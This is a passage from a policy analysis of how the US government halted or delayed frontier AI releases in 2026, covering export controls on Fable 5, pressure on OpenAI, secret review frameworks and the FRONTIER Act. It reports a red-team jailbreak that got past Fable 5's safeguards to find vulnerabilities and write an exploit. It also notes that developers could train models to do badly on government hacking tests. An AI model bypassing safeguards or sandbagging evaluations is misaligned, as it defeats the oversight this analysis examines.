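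The danger of political abuse is a stronger argument. A government that can delay a release can punish a company for its opinions, favor a friendly competitor, or demand military uses that the company has refused. *Survey: Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that half of those who knew about the government's dispute with Anthropic called penalizing the company overreach, while 35% considered it necessary for national security.

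Companies can also abuse their position, and outsiders have fewer remedies when they do. Citizens can vote a government out, and a company can challenge an official order in court, but neither remedy applies when a company lawfully releases a risky model. Government decisions have this advantage only when the government acts under published rules and gives reasons. If an official calls a chief executive and hints at consequences, a court may have nothing to review.

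### What a company changes by disclaiming the decision

OpenAI agrees in principle that companies should not decide alone. Its June 2 blueprint says that democratic processes, rather than any single developer or interest group, should determine how fast AI advances.

The proposals themselves are more modest. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block" a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken even CAISI's advisory role by underfunding it.

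The blueprint would do more about internal use. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most capable internal deployments and the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. METR currently needs an invitation to do that. However, the proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it might not apply to a breach caused entirely by an unreleased prototype, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face seven weeks later.

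OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. That would spare developers from following different rules in different states, and the blueprint would build on the state requirements. But the state laws are the only enforceable American rules of this kind, so the public would gain only if Congress passed a law at least as strong and funded it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted at odds with their own warnings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in early September, just as the company was reporting faster research. Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down while METR was gathering evidence that Anthropic had sped up. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have asked for international tools to control the pace, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international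 coordination to pace automated research*.

A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone's pace and still refuse to slow down alone, so these statements aren't necessarily hypocritical. They also make it harder for the same companies to tell Congress that any regulation would ruin them. But they leave every decision with the companies. Supporting a particular bill that lets someone outside the company refuse a release would be more convincing, but OpenAI's blueprint rules that out.

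### Whom the public wants to decide

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has the most direct polling on the question. The firm surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, while Fable 5 was offline, and asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of the respondents, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Eighty percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk", and 89% supported independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed.

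The 80% figure probably overestimates support for a real veto. The question didn't mention what people would lose if the government blocked a useful model, and it assumed the risk was already established. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Of the rest, about twice as many chose the government as Anthropic.

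ITIF's February poll seems to show the opposite. 53% of respondents would let companies restrict how others use their technology, including for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and only 29% would make them give the military full access. The two results are compatible, because one question was about who may restrict a use and the other about who may stop a release, and in both cases the larger group favored whoever wanted the tighter limit.

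Concern about the speed of AI development is widespread. Ortutay and Sanders report an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But this concern may not decide how people vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which AI came last of 13 issues that registered voters said they cared about. The poll was commissioned for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. In the same poll, voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, but the wording of the question favored that answer.

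Many people who want the government to decide also doubt that it will decide well. In October, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found doubt about the government across age groups and education levels. That may be why independent review is more popular than a government veto. A reviewer could be free of both the company's sales targets and the administration's politics. But if the reviewer finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, someone still needs the power to stop the release.

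## How the US government halted and delayed releases in 2026

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone, three days after launching it. Two weeks later, officials got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Congress had written no law specifically for halting or delaying AI releases, and President Trump had just signed an executive order that disclaimed any new power to license AI models.

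### The voluntary review

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final version gave it 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If the calls did change his mind, the industry helped weaken the review before he signed the order.

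On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the test concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but hacked poorly would not be covered.

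The agencies also had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could use it to ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organizations that would receive the model before the public.

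Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days run. CyberScoop describes them as the period before public release, while the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* puts them before release to trusted partners. The order's text supports Taft's reading, because it says the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", which implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

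The two readings can differ by several weeks. If a company plans to give selected partners a model three weeks before everyone else, the government could receive it 51 days before the public. Under CyberScoop's reading, the government would receive it 30 days before the public and only nine days before the partners. The two readings give the same date only when a company skips the partner stage.

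The order doesn't specify what happens on day 31. It sets no deadline for the government's verdict and no consequences for an unfavorable one. It also has no rule for what happens if the testers run late, unlike OpenAI's proposal of the same date.

The order's disclaimer is also narrow. It says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as the basis for a licensing system, but a later section expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. So when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 ten days later under export control law, Anthropic could not have used the disclaimer to stop it.

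### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

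Export controls usually stop companies from sending things such as weapons parts or advanced chips to certain countries without a license. US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the directive could apply to Anthropic's own staff. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's guide, describes the directive as an "is informed" restriction under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department imposes this kind of restriction by notifying a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect on notice, and the department doesn't have to write a general rule or invite public comment first. A vendor's guide is weak authority on law, but its description fits later reports that the department dropped a license requirement.

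The procedure is fast, and a company has few ways to resist it. The Act, passed in 2018, exempts export control decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions, so a company that objects may have to rely largely on constitutional claims. If Anthropic had sued, a court might also have had to decide whether giving foreign users Fable 5's answers, but not its weights, counts as exporting the model. Anthropic complied instead.

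The directive was poorly suited to the danger, which was that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. An American criminal could do that as well as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept the model online for every American, including any who knew how to bypass the safeguards. The directive protected the public as well as it did only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written. It also barred foreign employees who might have helped to fix the problem.

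The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' access. Such an order would be politically easier to issue, but it would harm hospitals and banks in allied countries.

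### The jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings with other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution. The jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

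The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It doubted that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

The government's case is harder to assess because the directive gave no details, and by the evening of June 12 Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. But the public facts support a reasonable case. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, so only safeguards keep ordinary users from hacking abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. Someone had found a gap in those safeguards within days. Anthropic pointed out that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but if officials wait for harm, they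 act too late to prevent it. A shutdown is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid.

Suppose, for illustration, that a week offline costs Anthropic and its users $1 billion, and that a major attack using Mythos-level abilities would do $200 billion in damage. A one-week shutdown is then worth it if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than half a percentage point. On June 12, an official with a new, unchecked report could reasonably have believed that a shutdown would do this. That became much harder to believe once tests showed that much weaker models could do the same things. The evidence therefore supports a halt of a few days better than the 19 days that the public went without Fable 5.

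Anthropic's tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, not everything a skilled attacker might have reached by developing the technique further. The company was also judging its own product. However, it reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had applied the export controls.

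Early testing had not prevented the dispute. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and other organizations worked with Anthropic to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The government therefore could have objected before June 9, but there was no agreement on how serious a jailbreak found later would have to be before anyone withdrew the model.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would have given officials and the company specific criteria to debate in June. But it shares a weakness with other marginal risk comparisons, because a jailbreak's score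 will fall as competing models improve, even if the jailbreak remains just as dangerous.

### The terms of the return

The government let Mythos 5 return first, allowing Anthropic on June 26 to offer it to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable 5, the version with the safeguards, stayed offline for another five days. This order makes sense if the aim is to help defenders, since Mythos 5 went to vetted organizations rather than the general public.

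The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra filter against the reported technique. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organizations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

The department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Anthropic published four, which it describes as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

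- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
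- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Most of these commitments should make the public safer. The third also has a drawback, because a tester that relies on a developer's computers and staff may find it harder to criticize that developer. Anthropic made the commitments while its main product was offline, so they may not have been fully voluntary. Outsiders can't tell which of the four the government demanded, or what would happen if Anthropic broke one.

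The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed preclearance. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

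In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it again asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

### A request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which was Sol. The company had begun discussing the release with the administration before June 12 and had previewed the models' capabilities for officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

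The Information reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to stagger the launch and asked it to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Sources also said that Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies. Axios' source gave a milder account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model.

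On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the government had approved. The company's own rules would have allowed a wider release. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI was adding what it called its most extensive safeguards to date. The government was therefore stricter than the company's safety framework, which is evidence that officials do more than ratify developers' decisions.

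OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process for later models. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Altman as saying, less diplomatically, that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model broadly in the second week of July, about two weeks after the preview (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, 2026).

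A request leaves even less for a court to review than an export control directive, because the company has formally agreed. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best model with 90 minutes' notice, so it knew what might happen if it refused. If OpenAI expected any shutdown to last 19 days, like Anthropic's, and counted only the lost days, a two-week wait would be the better choice if a shutdown was at least 74% likely. If a day offline after launch does twice as much harm as a day's delay before it, because customers have already built the model into their work, that threshold falls to 37%. The threat of a shutdown could therefore be enough reason to comply even if OpenAI wasn't certain it would be carried out. OpenAI may also have agreed for other reasons, such as keeping good relations with a large customer or sharing some of the officials' concerns, so its compliance doesn't prove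 that it felt threatened.

It is unclear what the two weeks achieved. For Fable 5, the delay produced an additional filter and a round of government testing. For GPT-5.6, neither Altman's remarks nor OpenAI's statement identifies a danger that the extra time removed.

### Officials choose the first users

When Anthropic selected the first Glasswing partners in April, smaller firms complained that a seller was deciding who could defend themselves. By late June, the government was making similar decisions. It approved the first users of GPT-5.6 case by case, and it also approved the American organizations that regained access to Mythos 5. OpenAI did not name the 20 or so organizations that first received GPT-5.6 or say what kind they were.

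Officials wanted this role to last. Under the executive order, they were already expected to help select trusted partners. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) cites an early July report in the Financial Times that the White House was negotiating standards with developers covering tests, timelines and who may have access.

There is a good argument for giving officials a say. A developer has reason to choose large customers who pay well, but an attack on a small water company mostly hurts people who have never bought anything from the developer. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing's first round of named partners included none of these organizations. The government may also know from its intelligence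 work which systems foreign hackers are targeting.

The objection is that officials can favor a company for reasons unrelated to security. Early access gives a bank, for example, an advantage over competitors because it can find flaws in its own software before they find theirs. The public evidence doesn't show that officials used their influence to reward political allies in June or July, but it wouldn't reveal such favoritism, since nobody published the criteria or the full list of organizations that applied. Anthropic also withheld names and was criticized for it, but the government has less excuse because it has no customer relationships to protect.

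### The framework stays secret

The White House said on Monday, August 3, that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had called for a framework designed "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them the next day. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

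After the briefing, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would share details only with participating companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) reported one leaked detail, that cheaper open-weight models would be exempt. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the document, and it appears to remain unpublished.

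The government has also made its testing less visible. Officials told CAISI, a civilian body, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the executive order into practice, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a struggle inside the administration over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public may see. The order had already put the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are covered, though CAISI had signed agreements in May to test models before release.

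Some of this secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review. Attackers could also learn which weaknesses officials worry about most. But the White House could publish deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the consequences of a bad result without revealing the tests.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the framework reportedly won't disclose which companies it covers, how officials evaluate models or who the trusted partners are. One of its essays argues that the White House's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines. An AI developer outside the process doesn't know what to prepare or when it may release its model. The FDA can keep a drug off the market for years, but the drug's maker knows what evidence the agency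 requires and receives a formal decision.

This ignorance gives the largest companies an advantage. A developer that has read the framework can start the 30-day review while it is still finishing a model, so the review delays the release little. A developer that learns late that its model is covered may lose the whole month, a third of a three-month lead. Large developers also have lawyers in Washington and security staff with the right clearances. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' concern that the government may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

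The reported exemption for cheaper open models would spare many small developers from the review, so the framework may harm them less than they fear. But these developers haven't read the exemption, so they can't rely on it. A startup whose models are improving needs to know at what cost or level of ability the exemption ends before it trains its next model.

Secrecy also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. In the week that OpenAI finally released GPT-5.6 broadly, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also released its leading model, Grok 4.5, to the public. The two models may have differed enough to justify different treatment, or officials may have treated them the same way. Outsiders can't check, because the threshold for a covered model is classified. Even if every decision was fair, this is a problem, because the government could more easily persuade companies to cooperate if it could prove its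 fairness.

### What happened after August

GPT-6 Astra, the best-documented release since then, reached the public weeks late, mainly because of OpenAI's own decisions. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was slowing the model's development, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the delay to the general pause after the Hugging Face breach and to extra time for safety work, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's detailed account of how it prepared Astra for release doesn't mention government review.

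The US government did review Astra, though, and was among the first testers with full access to its hacking abilities. On September 2, Altman called the administration's voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick, who had reportedly warned him in June, was interviewing him on stage, so Altman's praise is weak evidence that the process works well. The next day, OpenAI released the model to selected organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

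The length of that review is not public. OpenAI first released the model 27 days after its August 7 announcement, which would fit within the 30 days in the order. But OpenAI was also retesting the model and strengthening its safeguards during those weeks, and officials may have had access for only part of that time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much of the delay was due to the government and how much to the company.

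| Model | What happened | How long the public waited | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offline from June 12, back on July 1 | 19 days | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview on June 26, broad launch in the second week of July | About two weeks | White House offices and the commerce secretary, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed in August, first release on September 3 | Several weeks | OpenAI, under its own framework |

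Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 followed in November, and outsiders have to rely on what the developers choose to disclose about them. Because the review framework is unpublished, the public doesn't know when a review begins or ends. If officials raised an objection and the company quietly fixed the problem, the review would have succeeded, but the public might never hear about it. The public also might not hear about it if officials delayed a launch for a bad reason.

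### Licensing or improvised pressure

The United States arguably acquired de facto licensing in June, despite the disclaimer in the president's order. The government required a license for foreign users of Fable 5, and Lutnick later announced that it had approved the model. For GPT-5.6, officials approved individual customers before they approved the public launch. The National (2026) described the administration's measures as far more heavy-handed than anything President Biden had proposed, even though Trump had often criticized Biden's AI policies.

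The other reading is that officials improvised twice, delayed two products by a few weeks each and then settled into consultation. Quartz reported in late June that each company was working out its own way of keeping officials informed because there was no formal structure. A licensing system normally has set requirements for what applicants submit and applies to everyone who makes the same product. In June, the government had no finished framework, used a different instrument for each company and explained neither decision in detail. It also needed a reason to act each time. A developer whose model was less capable at hacking could apparently still launch it without asking anyone.

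For models with Mythos-level hacking abilities, the first reading, de facto licensing, describes June and early July better. Two companies had such models ready for the public, and neither could keep its model on general release until officials agreed. This fits de facto licensing even though officials improvised, because companies still needed their consent. Arguably the disorder made consent more important, since a company that doesn't know the rules has to ask officials before doing anything they might object to.

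There is too little evidence since August to show whether that arrangement lasted. What happened with Astra is consistent with a voluntary review, in which the company made the important decisions and kept officials informed. It is also consistent with a system in which companies cooperate because of what happened in June. Only a disagreement between a developer and the government would distinguish the two, and disagreement is less likely when a developer slows down on its own, as OpenAI did. A launch against officials' advice would be much more informative. If the government then did nothing, the review would be voluntary in practice.

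The government also had power over only some decisions. Its delays of 19 days and about two weeks were shorter than some that companies chose themselves. Anthropic, for example, had waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and offering the public a model of that class. The export controls restricted internal use, which few other rules do, but only for foreign employees. Under the directive, Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models to build the next ones while the public waited.

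## What governments could realistically do

Governments have seven main powers that could affect when a frontier model reaches users. The table compares how each would work in the United States, where most leading developers are based.

| Power | Legal authority now | Would officials know enough? | Could they act in time? | How officials or companies could abuse it | If the agency is short of staff |
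|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Partly, best for hacking | Yes, with early access | Officials suppress or slant results | Tests run late |
| License to release | None | Not yet for most risks | Weeks or months | Officials punish disfavored companies | Every launch waits |
| Emergency orders | Export controls, a poor fit | Rarely on the first day | Within hours | Officials shut down a product on thin evidence | Mistakes last longer |
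| Independent auditors | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, if they see everything | Over months | Companies hire lenient auditors | Bad auditors stay in business |
| Liability and insurance | Ordinary injury law, no compulsory cover | Courts find out afterward | No | Plaintiffs bring weak lawsuits | Little changes |
| Conditions on computing power | Chip exports, local permits | They can count chips but not judge models | Mainly before training | Officials favor certain firms | Companies underreport |
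| Government purchasing | Yes | As much as the contract demands | Yes, for government use | Officials demand fewer safeguards | Agencies accept promises on paper |

### A test that cannot stop a launch

CAISI already tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with it in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the center's duties. A developer can therefore stop cooperating, and an administration can end the program.

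OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make the test compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI still couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In a June 18 commentary on each of the blueprint's provisions, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the test as in effect "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement".

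Khan thinks the threat of bad publicity and lawsuits could be enough for most risks. But neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes the weakness worse, because the test is least effective when the agency is busiest.

As a rough calculation, suppose four developers each release a new version every 11 weeks, about as often as Anthropic updated Fable in 2026. Together they would release about 19 versions a year. If CAISI takes 30 days to test each one and can run only one test at a time, it would finish 12. The other seven, more than a third, could go out without a finished test. Two teams could complete 24 tests a year, but they would still fall behind if four developers launched in the same fortnight, as happened in November 2025.

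Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. A limited extension seems the better rule even for a well-funded agency, because companies would know the longest they might have to wait and officials couldn't block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The developer could give the model to vetted partners during the extension.

More staff would not solve every problem. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests. Some collaboration is unavoidable, since most of the expertise is inside those companies. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

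### Who would run the tests

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. If a qualified tester costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25 people and the British one for 200. (The cost per person is illustrative, and both bodies have other expenses.)

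Khan reads a draft House bill from earlier in 2026 as implying a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. He expects CAISI to find it harder to hire staff than to get computing power, because testing a model takes little computing power compared with training one, while AI companies pay far more than the government does. Many of the best candidates will have worked for those companies, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest.

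The center has leadership problems too. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Supporters say this could bring CAISI more influence and money. It could also help officials act quickly, since White House offices led the effort to delay GPT-5.6 in June. But critics fear the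 White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings, and outsiders would struggle to notice because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

### What a license would add

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until an official approves it. Anthropic proposed something close to this on June 10. Khan describes the proposal as a testing regime, like the Federal Aviation Administration's for certifying aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

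Some features of drug and aircraft approval would suit AI. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and its fees can help pay for the regulator's staff. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid part of the cost of reviewing their products, which allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more reviewers and decide faster. But the fees have also made the agency depend on the industry it regulates.

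The timetable for approving drugs would be too slow for AI. The FDA aims to decide on a new type of drug about ten months after accepting the application, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable in half that time. Unlike a drug, a model also has thousands of different uses, changes every few months and attracts people who look for jailbreaks.

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator lacks staff. The FAA has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers' own employees, and FAA officials did not fully understand a flight control system on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. A small AI regulator would have to rely on developers' staff at least as heavily. Yet the FAA had the power to ground every 737 MAX in the country, and it kept them grounded for 20 months. That power is easier to apply to AI than certification, because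 officials can use it after a specific problem appears.

Opponents of licensing argue that it would protect the largest companies. If a review cost $20 million, it would equal 0.05% of annual sales for a company that sells $40 billion, but 40% for one that sells $50 million. Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting small developers, but large companies could still shape the tests. Khan warns that even a neutral statute would in effect be "an industry regime" if it relied on benchmarks the industry wrote, so the regulator needs its own experts.

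Requiring a license also delays benefits. In the earlier example of a model that makes everyone 1% richer, a month's wait would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 290,000. That is a small reduction, though nobody could prove that a particular review had achieved it. If every model waits a month, the public stays a month behind, and the delay doesn't grow with each release. Waiting would do much more harm if reviews got longer as applications piled up, or if a model could save lives soon. Officials could reduce that harm by letting hospitals and security teams use a model during the review.

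The hardest objection to licensing is that officials could use it to punish or favor companies for political reasons. Supporters can reply that officials already have much of this power, since in June they held back two companies' models without publishing any criteria. A law that requires written reasons, deadlines and court review would make abuse easier to detect. But it would also strengthen that power for every future president, so the strength of the reply depends on those protections.

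### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It combines an emergency power with duties that grow with a company's size, but does not require a license to release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months.

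| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass an annual audit, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside verifier |

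A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A lab could therefore spend $20 billion on AI, sell nothing, and avoid the framework, the audit and the verifier. Yet a lab that keeps its best model for internal use may need them most. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't respond if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

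The emergency power would apply to all three tiers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover only certain users or uses. It would normally extend to new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would prevent developers from using distillation to evade the order.

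The bill's definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's and uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that could include a model that creates a material risk today even if any disaster were years away, which leaves the secretary a great deal of discretion.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The department has to justify the order at the hearing, although the secretary also decides the outcome. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary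 can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

Courts would become involved late because, apart from certain constitutional claims, they couldn't review a provisional order before a final one existed. The federal district court in Washington could review the final order. An administration could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, then let the order lapse without ever defending it before a judge. It couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, but the secretary wouldn't have to publish provisional orders.

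A company would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, when it initially received only verbal evidence. The order would have to describe the danger, give its basis, state the criteria for lifting the order and explain any fix that would remove the risk.

The bill would also make this the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other attempt, such as a repeat of the June export controls on those grounds. Officials might avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The clause would also do little about a threatening phone call if the company was too worried about its relationship with the government to sue.

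### The AI Kill Switch Act

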